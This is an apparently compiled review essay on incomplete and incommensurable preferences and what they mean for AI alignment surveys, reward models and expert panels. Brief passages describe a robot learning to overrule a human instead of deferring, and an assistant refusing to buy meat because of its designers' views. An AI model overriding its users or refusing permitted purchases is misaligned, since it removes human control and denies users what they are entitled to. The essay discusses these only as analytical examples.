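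A respondent could supply such a range by stating the highest sum she would definitely refuse for the ticket and the lowest she would definitely accept. This gives more information than a single "I cannot compare" because it distinguishes someone who hesitates only between $49 and $51, and is nearly indifferent, from someone who hesitates between $25 and $50. But the width of the range doesn't show whether the respondent is uncertain or finds the options incommensurable.

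### Ranking people by ranges

Burone and Decancq measured well-being by "equivalent income", the income that, together with perfect health and perfect social relations, would be exactly as good for a person as her present life. If her health is poor and she would give up much of her income to be well, her equivalent income is low. If her preferences are incomplete, her equivalent income is a range. Ranges make it difficult to rank people, which governments have to do if they want to help the worst-off.

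In a February 2022 survey, 2,050 Dutch adults each compared their own life with an imaginary one that had perfect health and social relations but half their income. If they chose the imaginary life, the next one came with less money, and if they chose their own, the next one came with more. Each choice halved the remaining income range, for up to ten rounds. "I don't know" ended the sequence, and 26 per cent of people gave that answer.

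To rank everyone, Burone and Decancq turn each range into one number:

well-being = (1 − α) × lowest equivalent income + α × highest equivalent income

The weight α can be anything from 0, which counts only the bottom of the range, to 1, which counts only the top. Suppose Anna's range runs from €600 to €1,600 a month, and Ben's equivalent income is exactly €1,000. Anna counts as worse off than Ben if α is below 0.4 and better off if it is above. Nothing Anna or Ben has said determines α. A low value protects people who might be badly off, while a high value gives priority to people who are known to be badly off.

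Burone and Decancq prove that this is the only formula that satisfies four conditions. People with the same range must have the same well-being, raising both ends of a range must not lower well-being, and well-being must equal the equivalent income when there is no range. Fourth, a rise at one end of the range can always offset a fall at the other, at a fixed rate set by α. This last condition comes close to assuming the formula, and Burone and Decancq say they chose it for simplicity. Their main point doesn't depend on the proof, because any rule that ranks Anna against Ben must decide something that Anna has left undecided.

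In the Dutch data, about 88 per cent of pairs of people were ranked in the same order for every α. The rankings differed much more at the bottom. Of the worst-off tenth when α was 0, only 42 or 45 per cent (the paper gives both figures) were still in the bottom tenth when α was 1.

| | Bottom tenth, α = 0 | Bottom tenth, α = 0.5 | Bottom tenth, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered "I don't know" | 65% | 32% | 20% |
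| Average monthly income | €1,606 | €1,111 | €1,075 |

The whole sample's average income was about €1,800, so the seemingly cautious rule prioritized many people who were not especially poor but had not ranked their lives against the alternatives. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (perfect equality) to 100, also varied by about five points depending on α.

The survey method probably exaggerates these differences. When someone said "I don't know", the questions stopped and Burone and Decancq recorded the whole remaining range. A woman with €1,800 a month who was unsure about an imaginary life with €900 got a range from zero to €1,800, even if she would have rejected €800 and accepted €1,000 without hesitation. With α at 0, her well-being is zero. About 5 per cent of people stopped at the first question, enough to fill half of the bottom tenth. Asking about a few lower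 and higher incomes after each "I don't know" would show where the range actually begins and ends.

Burone and Decancq argue that most "I don't know" answers reflect real difficulty rather than a wish to save effort. People took longer over rounds that ended in this answer, and those in worse health, for whom perfect health was a bigger change, gave it more often. University graduates also gave it slightly more often, though the difference was not significant at the usual level. Krosnick and colleagues would predict the opposite. But people who found the questions unclear were also more likely to answer this way, so some of these answers probably reflected confusion.

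Burone and Decancq take no position on whether the rest was uncertainty or incommensurability, but they suggest that the reason for a range might affect the choice of α. They also warn that people could learn to exploit a low α. If a wide range brings priority for help, anyone who wants help has a reason to say she doesn't know.

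## What do the surveys used to align AI systems record?

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use surveys to teach the models which answers people want. In preference-based alignment, a language model writes two answers to the same request, and a person called an annotator marks the better one. Developers use thousands of these comparisons to train a second system, the reward model, which scores answers. They then adjust the language model so its answers score higher.

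*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, gives the most common formula for training a reward model, known as the Bradley–Terry model. If d is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, then:

chance that an annotator picks A = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance, a lead of one point means 73 per cent, and a lead of two points means 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the annotators' choices as closely as possible.

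Each answer has a single score, so the formula assumes completeness, and the small-improvement argument shows how that assumption can fail. Suppose annotators split evenly between A and B, and 90 per cent of them pick A+, a slightly better version of A, over A. To fit both results, the reward model must give A and B the same score, so it must also predict that 90 per cent will pick A+ over B. If A and B are incommensurable, the real figure might be 55 per cent. No set of scores fits all three results, so the reward model will get at least one of them wrong.

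### What annotators can answer

HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic that researchers still use, has the simplest format. Each record contains a request, two answers and a label for the one the annotator preferred, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). Annotators can't record a tie. One part of the dataset is about helpfulness and the other about harmlessness, so annotators don't have to weigh one against the other. But researchers sometimes train a single model on both parts. How that model balances helpfulness against harmlessness then depends partly on the mix of comparisons, since nobody asked the annotators about the trade-off.

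MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, lets annotators mark a preference as clear or slight, or call a tie. They also compare the answers separately for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that ties make up 26 per cent of the annotations left after very long texts are removed, and excludes them from both training and testing. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also excludes ties. The reward model still scores both answers in a tied pair, so it ranks them even though the annotators did not.

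Other datasets ask for scores, which hide incommensurability even more. Someone who gives two answers 70 out of 100 has rated them equal, even if she didn't mean to. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines two such datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, and finds systematic inconsistencies in people's scores. Some of these could come from people who found the answers incommensurable, but tired or careless annotators would also be inconsistent.

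In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) write that annotators of alignment data generally cannot say that two answers are incomparable. If annotators can call a tie, they have to use that option for indifference, uncertainty and incommensurability. Adding an "unsure" option would help only a little, because Nielsen and Rigotti's participants used "I don't know" for ignorance as well as for hard comparisons.

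Researchers could use the answers already collected in MultiPref to help interpret its ties. An annotator who rates two answers as tied overall and on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness is probably indifferent. If she calls an overall tie but finds one answer more helpful and the other more truthful, the tie is more likely to reflect incommensurability, though she may also think the advantages cancel exactly or be unsure how to weigh them.

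Some researchers are designing training methods that could use a richer answer. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) sets out a framework for incomparability in which the system learns a separate reward for each objective. The system also learns how likely an expert is to give each possible answer, based on how far apart the options are on each objective.

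### Wang's doubts about asking

If someone chooses Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday, the recorded choice doesn't show whether she preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or found the choice hard and then formed a preference by thinking about it. An AI system trained on that choice therefore can't reliably learn what she values. Wang calls this weakness of preference data "the unreliability problem".

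An obvious remedy is to offer "incommensurable" as an answer alongside "equally good". Wang doubts that this would work, for reasons that build on one another. Data on people's behavior rarely distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty, and the concept is not commonplace. The new answer would be useful only if respondents could reliably tell the three apart, which requires "rigorous conceptual work", and Wang thinks it hardly feasible to expect this of a whole population. (Wang also rejects leaving the task to a few experts, as undemocratic.)

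The claim about data is right for the datasets that AI developers use. But Wang goes too far in also writing that choices alone cannot clearly distinguish incommensurability from equality. Gerasimou's experiment with gift cards and Halevy's with shapes both separated indifference from incomplete preferences under fairly weak assumptions. Neither separated incommensurability from uncertainty, so that part of Wang's claim still holds.

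Wang is also right that few people know the concept, but respondents can report a state without having a name for it. About a fifth of the people who compared law with art in Messerli and Reuter's study gave all three answers that the small-improvement argument requires, without any training. "Indifference" is a technical term too, and survey designers can write "exactly as good" instead.

Nielsen and Rigotti's results suggest that ordinary people can distinguish having no ranking from ranking two things equally. There is much less evidence that they can distinguish incommensurability from uncertainty, because experimenters have rarely, if ever, offered both answers together.

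The claim about scale seems to assume that each respondent must correctly classify her own reason for not choosing. A survey can tolerate some mistakes if researchers measure how often people wrongly tick the incommensurability option. Suppose that 30 per cent of the people who decline to choose tick it. On a check question where one option is definitely better but the deciding fact is hidden, 20 per cent tick it by mistake. If people who are indifferent or unsure make this mistake equally often on the real question, at least one in eight of those who declined must find the options incommensurable. (If p is their share, p + 0.2 × (1 − p) must be at least 0.3, so p is at least 0.125.) The researcher doesn't know which individuals they are, but often she needs only the proportion.

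AI developers can also train respondents more easily than pollsters can. Annotators already work from written instructions and judge many pairs, so an hour of training would add little to the cost of each answer. Burone and Decancq trained members of the Dutch public for a harder task, comparing whole lives. Wang may still be right that people can't separate incommensurability from uncertainty, but nobody has properly tested that prediction.

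### Flipping a coin for a kidney

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, studied what happens when an AI system is supposed to follow people's values and those people can decline to choose. They recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk and asked which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Respondents knew each patient's age, number of dependent children and daily number of alcoholic drinks before diagnosis. They also knew that the patient who didn't get the kidney would probably die within a year.

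In the first study, everyone compared the same 15 pairs of patients. One group of 62 people could answer "flip a coin", while another group of 60 had to choose a patient. The table adds up their answers for the more popular and the less popular patient in each pair.

| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Flip a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could flip a coin | 581 (62%) | 74 (8%) | 275 (30%) |
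| Had to choose | 751 (83%) | 149 (17%) | not offered |

McElfresh and colleagues used these figures to test the two usual ways of handling responses from people who won't choose. Leaving out the coin flips gives the more popular patients 89 per cent of the votes, and counting each flip as half a vote for each patient gives them 77 per cent. Both figures differ significantly from the 83 per cent those patients received when people had to choose. However, the test treats each person's 15 answers as if they came from 15 different people.

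Reaching 83 per cent would require about 71 per cent of the coin flips to go to the more popular patient. So if the two groups were alike, many of the people who wanted a coin leaned towards one patient, mostly the same one, which is hard to explain if they were indifferent.

Offering a coin flip didn't change which patient was more popular in any of the 15 pairs, but it changed some margins greatly. In one pair, 54 of the 60 people who had to choose picked the same patient. When a coin was available, only 22 of 62 picked that patient and 35 flipped. McElfresh and colleagues describe a similar case, in which two patients differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People overwhelmingly save the lighter drinker if they have to choose, but most would rather flip a coin. An AI system trained on the forced choices would learn to treat a difference of one drink a week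 as decisive.

Nothing counts in favor of the heavier drinker, so this case is not a hard comparison in the usual sense. People who flip a coin may think that such a small difference shouldn't matter, or that fairness requires giving both patients a chance. Many of the other pairs were similar. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reused 14 of them, and in nine of those the patients differed in only one respect. The first study shows that coin flips are not random choices in disguise, but few of its pairs could have revealed incommensurability.

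### Five explanations for a coin flip

The second study tried to find out why people flip the coin. In one group, 132 people each compared 40 pairs of randomly generated patients with the option to flip, and 106 used it at least once. Another 132 people saw the same pairs without that option. McElfresh and colleagues assumed that everyone scores a patient by weighting age, drinking and dependents, with some random error, and they proposed five rules for when a person flips. They fitted each rule to half of a person's answers and tested it on the other half.

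| When the person flips a coin | Best fit among 106 who could flip | Best fit among 132 who had to choose | Chance given to a typical person's actual answers (could flip) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patients' scores are close | 29 | 26 | 43% |
| The scores are far apart | 11 | 31 | 41% |
| Both scores are low | 8 | 1 | 41% |
| Both scores are high | 22 | 1 | 44% |
| Neither patient is better in every respect | 0 | 2 | 39% |
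| Standard choice formula | 5 | 4 | 41% |
| Random answers | 1 | 6 | 33% |
| Neural network | 30 | 61 | 32% |

The last column shows each model's fit as a percentage. A model that guessed among the three answers would score 33 per cent.

Researchers usually assume the first rule, under which people flip because the patients are nearly equal. It was the best fit for only 29 of the 106 people, and McElfresh and colleagues conclude that not everyone flips for that reason. They are probably right, but we can't tell from the results why any particular person flipped, because the five rules predict almost equally well and 20 answers are too few to choose between them. The neural network was the best fit for more people than any rule, but for the typical person it did worse than guessing, apparently because it had memorised the answers it was trained on.

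Some of the results are also puzzling. McElfresh and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear why anyone would flip a coin because one patient is much better than the other. The rule about two high scores fitted 22 people who could flip a coin but only one who had to choose. The researchers suggest that people may use this rule only when they can flip a coin, or that the researchers' own assumptions about forced choice may be wrong.

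The fifth rule comes closest to incommensurability, but it is an extreme version, and it wasn't the best fit for anyone in the group that could flip. In the example of law and music, a large enough rise in income made law the better career. A person following the strict form of the fifth rule would flip a coin however much law paid, because music would still offer more artistic satisfaction. This result suggests that people don't always flip when there is a trade-off. A rule with a limited range of weights would have been a fairer test of incommensurability, but McElfresh and colleagues didn't include one.

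They also equate the first rule with Chang's parity, which seems to be a mistake. Chang thinks Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par even though they are very different, whereas the first rule applies to patients who are nearly the same in value.

Like the coin tosses in earlier experiments, these flips don't distinguish between indifference, uncertainty and incommensurability. Respondents may also flip to be fair or to avoid being responsible for a death. A developer who adds a coin-flip option to a survey will find out that some forced choices were misleading, but will need a second question to find out why.

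### Do language models hesitate where people do?

Dickerson and colleagues put McElfresh's questions to language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and let them flip a coin instead of choosing a patient. The models rarely did so, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which flipped most often, did so much less than people. Replacing the coin with "both patients deserve the kidney", "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" changed some models' answers slightly, but they still rarely declined to choose. When they had to choose, the models' answers also varied less than people's. About 17 per cent of people's answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2 and 6 per cent of each model's.

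Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on the choices of McElfresh's respondents. None of the models had flipped a coin before training, and all of them did afterwards. But more than 60 per cent of their flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and they did not flip in more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had. Some of these errors were probably unavoidable, because people differ in when they want to flip a coin.

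Those models are now old, and later studies have found much more hesitation. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) presented models with two patients who differed only in whether they had harmed their own health in the past, with any medical effect of this ruled out. Models chose "flip a coin" in 73.5 per cent of trials, "decide randomly" in 79.3 per cent and "decline to choose" in 59.1 per cent. The paper's explanation is that models decide readily when a patient's age or dependents give them a legitimate reason, but refuse to decide on blame alone.

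*Act or Escalate?* (2026) gave models dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a project about whom a self-driving car should spare, and let them pass the decision on. They did so in 68 to 100 per cent of cases. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models in the kidney research, did so in at least 97 per cent, so newer models can't fully explain the contrast with that research. A model's apparent indecision seems to depend heavily on the question and on how it lets the model avoid choosing. Passing on nearly every decision also doesn't show that a model can identify the hard dilemmas.

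Developers can also measure how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options, but Wang notes that an even spread could come from equality or uncertainty as easily as from incommensurability. A language model might learn to predict which choices people find incommensurable, but it would need examples labelled by people in a survey that separates the three states.

### Why forced choice makes a rational person look careless

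Benavoli and colleagues work out what an AI system would infer from someone who has to choose between options she finds incomparable. They suppose that she values the options in two ways that sometimes conflict, and that she combines the two using a weight that varies a little from one choice to the next.

In the law and music example, suppose that her weight on income averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that law's income score has risen from 9 to 10. At the average weight, the improved legal career scores 6.5, while music and the original legal career each score 6. She will always choose the improved legal career over the original, because no weight makes a lower income better. But she will choose music over the improved legal career whenever her weight on income falls below about 0.45, which happens about 18 per cent of the time.

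A system built on the assumption that she has one fixed scale will classify nearly one in five of her comparisons as mistakes, though she has made none. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when the weight varies only slightly, her choices look almost exactly like those of someone with a single scale who makes random errors. The apparent errors are larger when her two ways of valuing the options conflict more. The kidney judgements that Boerstler and colleagues collected fit this pattern, since people changed their answers far more often on the difficult pairs than on the easy ones.

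The mistake could affect whether an AI system accepts human supervision. Benavoli and colleagues analyse a game in which a robot whose goal is to satisfy a human's preferences can act at once, do nothing or let her decide. If she never makes errors, letting her decide is never worse than the alternatives. If she does make errors and the robot is certain about her preferences, it does better by never letting her decide. A robot that has learned from forced choices, and is certain of what it has learned, may therefore overrule someone whose choices were all reasonable. If the human is rational and can say that options are incomparable, letting her decide is again never worse.

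The robot in this result is unrealistically certain, and Benavoli and colleagues recommend building systems that represent their own uncertainty. Whether such a system should consult a person who seems to make errors depends on the case.

The same choices could also come from someone who believes that one weight is correct but doesn't know what it is, and tries a slightly different one each time. Some of her choices would be mistakes, because they would rest on the wrong weight. The robot can't tell the two people apart by watching them choose, though it has a reason to correct only the second.

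### An ensemble of reward models

Wang proposes changing the reward model to an ensemble, a set of reward models with slightly different weights. Wang borrows the idea from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who liken a person's permissible rankings to the members of a jury. If all the models favor one option, the AI system prefers it. If they all score two options the same, the system is indifferent. If they disagree, it reports a hard choice.

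Suppose an ensemble has three reward models, which put weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on income. When law's income score is 10, the first model ranks music higher and the other two rank law higher, so the system reports a hard choice. When the score is 12, all three rank law higher. The ensemble therefore passes the small-improvement test, which a single reward model can't do. Wang presents the ensemble as an untested concept and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

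The ensemble needs the right range of weights, which ordinary preference data can't provide. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trains an ensemble in which the share of reward models favoring an answer matches the share of annotators who preferred it. This represents disagreement between people well, but it doesn't show whether any of them found the options incommensurable. The ensemble will split evenly if half of the annotators firmly prefer a career in law and the other half firmly prefer one in music, even though nobody found the choice hard. If everyone finds the careers incommensurable but picks law when forced to choose, the ensemble will be unanimous.

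A survey could find one person's range of weights by improving and worsening an option until her answer changes. Someone whose weight on income ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 will prefer law once law's income score rises above 11.5, and music once that score falls below about 7.3. The careers tie at 11.5 only if the weight is 0.4, and at 7.3 only if it is 0.6, so the two scores give the ends of her range. The calculation assumes the survey already has separate scores for income and artistic satisfaction, which is a reason to collect judgements on each objective, as MultiPref does.

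A person who is unsure of the correct weight could give the same two points. Wang distinguishes the ensemble from existing methods for handling uncertainty, which assume that one set of weights is correct. But the difference is in what the weights mean, and the reward models would be identical in both cases. The system has a reason to find out more about her weights only if she is unsure of them. To tell the two cases apart, the survey would have to ask her why she declined to choose, a question Wang doubts people can answer.

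Comparisons also leave out how much each request matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves this with two people who agree on the better answer to every request but care about different requests, such as medical advice and poetry. If one language model is better at medicine and another at poetry, the two people want different models. Their comparisons are identical, so no method that trains on those comparisons can satisfy both. The paper suggests asking how much people would pay for the better answer. Someone who can't weigh medical advice against poetry might reply with a range, and the ensemble would need that range too.

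### Norms instead of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that developers should stop treating preferences as the target of alignment. They cite the experiments by Cettolin and Riedl and by Nielsen and Rigotti as evidence that people have incomplete preferences, which a single reward score can only approximate. Their example is a person choosing between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

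Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that preferences leave out people's reasons. On their account, people judge options by separate values, such as honesty or beauty, then combine these judgements where they can and leave some options unranked where they can't. A choice between two answers records only the result of this process. The researchers accept learning from rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values against one another. For broader tasks, they think that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those norms.

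Wang replies that developers will go on using preferences because behavioral data are abundant and the alternatives depend more on experts and are less democratic. Wang also argues that norms can conflict as preferences do. An assistant may have to choose between an honest answer and a kind one, and the two may be incommensurable. Wang's further claim that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat incommensurability as bounded rationality seems unfair, because they discuss people's limited reasoning separately and attribute incomplete preferences to values that have no common scale.

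The argument about conflicting norms is Wang's strongest, but a norm can guide an assistant without ranking its options. It might require the assistant to explain both options and leave the decision to the user, as a good doctor does when two treatments suit different priorities. A self-driving car must act too quickly for that, so its designers would have to decide the trade-off in advance. They would also have to find out which norms people accept, and if they used a survey with only two answers, they would face the same problem again.

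## Would a small panel of experts give AI systems legitimate values?

If most people can't reliably tell incommensurability from indifference and uncertainty, AI developers could question only people who can. They might train a dozen philosophers or doctors, have them compare options, and teach an AI system to follow their answers. Wang doubts that a whole population could learn the distinction, but also rejects relying on a small group of experts because it would lack "representativeness and democratic legitimacy". If Wang is right on both points, developers would have to either accept unreliable answers from the population or rely on experts who can't legitimately speak for it.

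Representativeness and legitimacy are separate, and a panel can have one without the other. An unrepresentative panel gives an inaccurate picture of the public, while an illegitimate one has no right to decide for others, however accurate its answers are. A random sample of citizens represents the public well, but a company that secretly used their answers to decide who gets a kidney would not be acting legitimately. A parliament can pass legitimate laws even though its members are usually older and richer than the voters.

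How strong both complaints are depends on the question the panel is asked. Experts can't report what the public prefers, because each of them knows only her own preferences. A wine critic can't find out which wine a stranger likes by tasting the wines herself. But if the question is which option is better, or whether either is better, an expert might know the answer when most people don't.

Wang gives some weight to expert opinion on the second kind of question. In one argument, Wang imagines that all experts in ethics agree, with certainty, that no precise weighting of our values is correct. An AI system that couldn't recognise the resulting hard choices would be misaligned with those experts. This is in slight tension with Wang's objection to expert panels, but Wang could reply that knowing which choices are hard doesn't give anyone the right to make them.

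### What twelve people can represent

Suppose nine of the 12 experts on a panel (75 per cent) call two medical treatments incommensurable. If the 12 are a random sample of similar experts, the 95 per cent Wilson confidence interval runs from about 47 to 91 per cent, so the panel can't establish that most such experts share that view. If 90 experts out of 120 gave the same answer, the interval would narrow to about 67 to 82 per cent.

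Neither interval applies to the public. If 30 per cent of the public find the treatments incommensurable, adding more experts only makes the estimate of the share of experts who do more precise. There is some reason to expect the two shares to differ, since only about a third of the people who faced the choice between law and art in Messerli and Reuter's study found it hard, although it is a standard example among philosophers. Professional training could also affect the result, since a philosopher who has taught Chang's work for 20 years may find far more options incommensurable than an economist who has always assumed completeness.

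A small panel can also miss a minority view completely. If 10 per cent of the public hold a view, a panel of 12 people chosen at random has a 28 per cent chance of including nobody who holds it.

People who seem to agree on a value may mean different things by it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyses written answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness appeared in 49 per cent of the answers, and no other value reached a quarter. But some people who wanted truthfulness meant claims with sources, some meant the opinions of experts, and some wanted to hear unpopular views. The paper also describes the Global AI Dialogues, in which people from several countries agreed that AI in education should be accessible. Nigerian participants took this to be about the quality of the answers, while Japanese and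 German participants thought it was about personalisation. Experts from one country could easily agree on a word without noticing that much of the world uses it differently.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides et al., 2026) shows what happens when a small group represents everyone. The researchers asked people to compare the results of possible rules for allocating donor hearts in the United States. Each comparison covered six outcomes, including the years of life gained per heart, survival on the waiting list, and the share of disadvantaged patients who receive a transplant. A computer chose each new comparison based on the person's earlier answers, and needed about 40 comparisons per person to estimate how much weight they gave each outcome.

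The 26 people who finished came from academic communities. On average they gave years of life gained a weight of 0.37 out of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.17, so the average for similar people probably lies between 0.30 and 0.44. They disagreed more, relative to the average, about patients who are hard to match for biological reasons. The average weight there was 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16, so most people cared very little about this and a few cared a great deal.

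Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the 26 sets of weights and designed an allocation rule to match the average. In a simulation, it achieved 95 per cent of the best possible score, compared with 66 per cent for the current American system. They describe their rule as better aligned with human values, but the score is based on the weights of those 26 people. Nobody knows how the two rules would compare on the weights of patients, donors' families or the general public.

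### Are ethicists better judges?

Experts might deserve to answer for others if they judge better, but it is not obvious what makes someone a moral expert. Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce (2024) discuss three accounts in *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*. On the first, a moral expert is an authority whose judgements other people have good reason to rely on. On the second, a moral expert is someone skilled at acting well, and the third account combines the two. A panel needs the first kind of expert, since someone who is skilled at acting well may not be good at answering questionnaires.

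Psychologists and philosophers have tested whether training in philosophy makes moral judgements more stable. Fischer, Engelhardt and Herbelot (2022), in *Philosophers’ linguistic expertise*, review eight such studies, and in all eight, irrelevant factors or biases influenced the philosophers. Four of the studies compared specialists in ethics with laypeople on trolley problems (in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley by letting one person die) and similar cases:

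- In two studies by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, the order of the cases affected ethicists as much as laypeople. Asking them to reflect didn't reduce the effect, and neither did their own expertise on the issue.
- Wiegmann and colleagues found that ethicists were no less sensitive than laypeople to the order of the cases, or to irrelevant extra answers on the list.
- Horvath and Wiegmann found that ethicists were susceptible to almost as many framing effects as laypeople, meaning that their judgements changed when the same case came in different words.

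The finding about extra answers is the most relevant to a panel, because an incommensurability answer is an extra answer. Adding it might change how experts use the other answers, whether or not they find the options incommensurable. Reuter and Messerli found a large order effect among ordinary respondents, and these studies give no reason to expect experts to be unaffected. A panel therefore needs the same precautions as a public survey, such as varying the order of the questions.

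In their own experiment, Fischer and colleagues asked academic philosophers and psychology students to rate how plausible various sentences were. The philosophers were better at fitting a word's meaning to its context, but they were about as prone as the students to let its most familiar sense influence them where the context ruled it out. For example, a zombie in philosophy is a being that looks and behaves exactly like a person, so the reader has to ignore the familiar image of a rotting corpse. Philosophers may well learn the definition of "incommensurable" faster than other people, but they could still slip back into its everyday meaning.

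None of this shows that ethicists are bad judges, because the stability of a judgement doesn't settle whether it is right. As Fischer and colleagues acknowledge, there is no uncontroversial way to tell which judgements about such cases are accurate. We can compare a weather forecaster's predictions with the weather, but we have no similar test for someone who says that neither of two careers is better. A panellist can show that she doesn't mistake ignorance for incommensurability by correctly answering check questions like the one about apartments with hidden rents, but this doesn't prove that she gives income and artistic satisfaction the right weights.

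Expertise in building AI systems is a poor substitute for expertise in values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead.

### Who may decide for other people?

Huang, Papyshev and Wong (2024), in *Democratizing value alignment*, call the usual ways of aligning AI systems "authoritarian". These methods include learning from human feedback and constitutional AI, which trains a system to follow a written list of principles. Huang and colleagues object that they give some people more power than others, lack transparency and leave out many opinions. They propose modelling moral reasoning as a process of balancing several principles, and giving users more control over which values influence the system.

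Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, think that these critics confuse deciding what rules an AI system should follow with building a system that follows them. Human feedback and constitutional AI address only the second problem, and either method could take its content from experts or from everyone affected. That is right about the methods, but it doesn't answer the complaint about power, because as long as a company picks the annotators or writes the constitution, it also decides whose values count.

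Letting users set the values would remove the need for a panel in some cases. Two people can have assistants that weigh honesty and kindness differently, and neither is responsible for the other's choice. This wouldn't work for allocating donor hearts, because everyone on the waiting list is subject to the same rule. Somebody has to choose that rule for other people, and there are several views about who has the right to.

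**People whom a decision binds should have a say in it.** Steingrüber and Baum think the best argument for this is about coercion. They imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat because its designers disapprove of meat. The designers are restricting what the user can do, much as an abusive partner does by controlling a bank account. If we knew the rule was correct, we could justify the restriction by showing why. But reasonable people disagree about such rules, and about whether there is a correct one, so we can't justify it that way. A fair vote among everyone affected might justify it instead.

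The strength of this argument depends on how much coercion is involved. Steingrüber and Baum point out that a supermarket selling only vegan food doesn't coerce anyone who can shop elsewhere, and neither does an AI assistant with competitors. They suggest that offering a range of differently aligned systems could prevent coercion even if experts designed all of them. A patient who needs a heart transplant can't go elsewhere, so she has a much stronger claim to a say than someone choosing a chatbot.

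Public participation may also lead to better decisions. People often know better than experts what is good for them, though critics reply that people also vote against their own interests. John (2025) argues in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* that when everyone has a say, every moral theory gets some influence, so one mistaken theory is less likely to control everything. A dozen experts who share a theory don't provide this protection. But people who disagree deeply may agree only on rules too vague to guide an AI system, in which case whoever fills in the details is again imposing values.

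**Demonstrated expertise can earn authority.** Philosophers call rule by the knowledgeable "epistocracy". Jason Brennan, one of its defenders, argues that nobody should have to live under policies that voters chose in ignorance, just as nobody should go to prison because jurors ignored the evidence. David Estlund replies that knowing better doesn't by itself give a person the right to be in charge. A doctor may know exactly what a patient ought to eat, but that doesn't entitle her to force the patient to eat it.

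Raz, who devised the example of the lawyer and the clarinettist, also argued that, roughly, an authority is legitimate for someone if she will do what she has reason to do more reliably by following its instructions than by deciding for herself. A food inspector passes this test, because people who avoid the restaurants she closes are ill less often. But on this theory, experts have little authority over choices between incommensurable options. If there are good reasons for either career and neither is better, an expert who tells a woman to choose law can't help her do what she has reason to do any more reliably. At most, the expert has authority to tell her that neither career is better.

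People sometimes need a common rule even when no rule is best, as with which side of the road to drive on. The same is true of allocating donor hearts, so somebody has to pick a rule. But if the experts are right that several rules are acceptable, their expertise gives them no basis for choosing among those rules.

A mathematical argument about majorities leads to the same point. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows:

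| Group | Chance that each person is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 11 people | 60% | 75% |
| 101 people | 60% | 98% |
| 11 people | 80% | 99% |
| 101 people | 45% | 16% |

Writers often use the theorem to defend democracy, but Steingrüber and Baum note that defenders of expert rule can use it too. As the table shows, eleven people who are right 80 per cent of the time do slightly better than 101 who are right 60 per cent of the time, and a large group of people who are usually wrong does very badly. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer. If two treatments are incommensurable, neither is better, so a majority of 52 to 48 for one of them doesn't show that it is better. The theorem could still apply to the question of whether the treatments are incommensurable.

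Experts who are unsure which moral theory is true could use a rule called "maximise expected choiceworthiness". They would score each option under each theory, weight each score by how likely the theory is to be true, and choose the option with the highest total. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that such a rule might justify an expert panel's decisions despite moral disagreement. But the rule treats disagreement as evidence about a correct answer that nobody knows, so it deals with uncertainty, not incommensurability.

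**A fair procedure matters more than who answers.** On this view, someone who loses can accept the result if the procedure treated her like everyone else. This is most convincing when the options are incommensurable, because no option was better than the one chosen, so the loser can object only to how the choice was made. Steingrüber and Baum count voting, deliberation and selection by lot as democratic procedures if they are carried out properly, but they don't count a knockout bowling tournament.

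However, a procedure can't justify itself. A rule that everyone's vote counts equally rests on a value that somebody affected might reasonably reject. This is a good objection to the idea that only procedure matters, but it doesn't favor a panel of experts, since somebody also has to justify how the experts were selected.

Experts may have the better claim to judge whether a choice is hard, at least once they have shown that they can recognise hard choices, but they have no special claim to make those choices. If an AI system has to follow one rule for everyone, the people who must live with that rule have the stronger claim to choose it.

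### What experts can do without answering for the public

Steingrüber and Baum divide the work of setting rules into finding the relevant considerations, measuring how much each one counts, and combining them. They suggest that experts could handle some of these steps and the public the rest. Incommensurability mostly arises at the second step. Surgeons know that a long journey can harm a donated organ, but they don't learn in training how many lives it is worth losing to give every region an equal chance.

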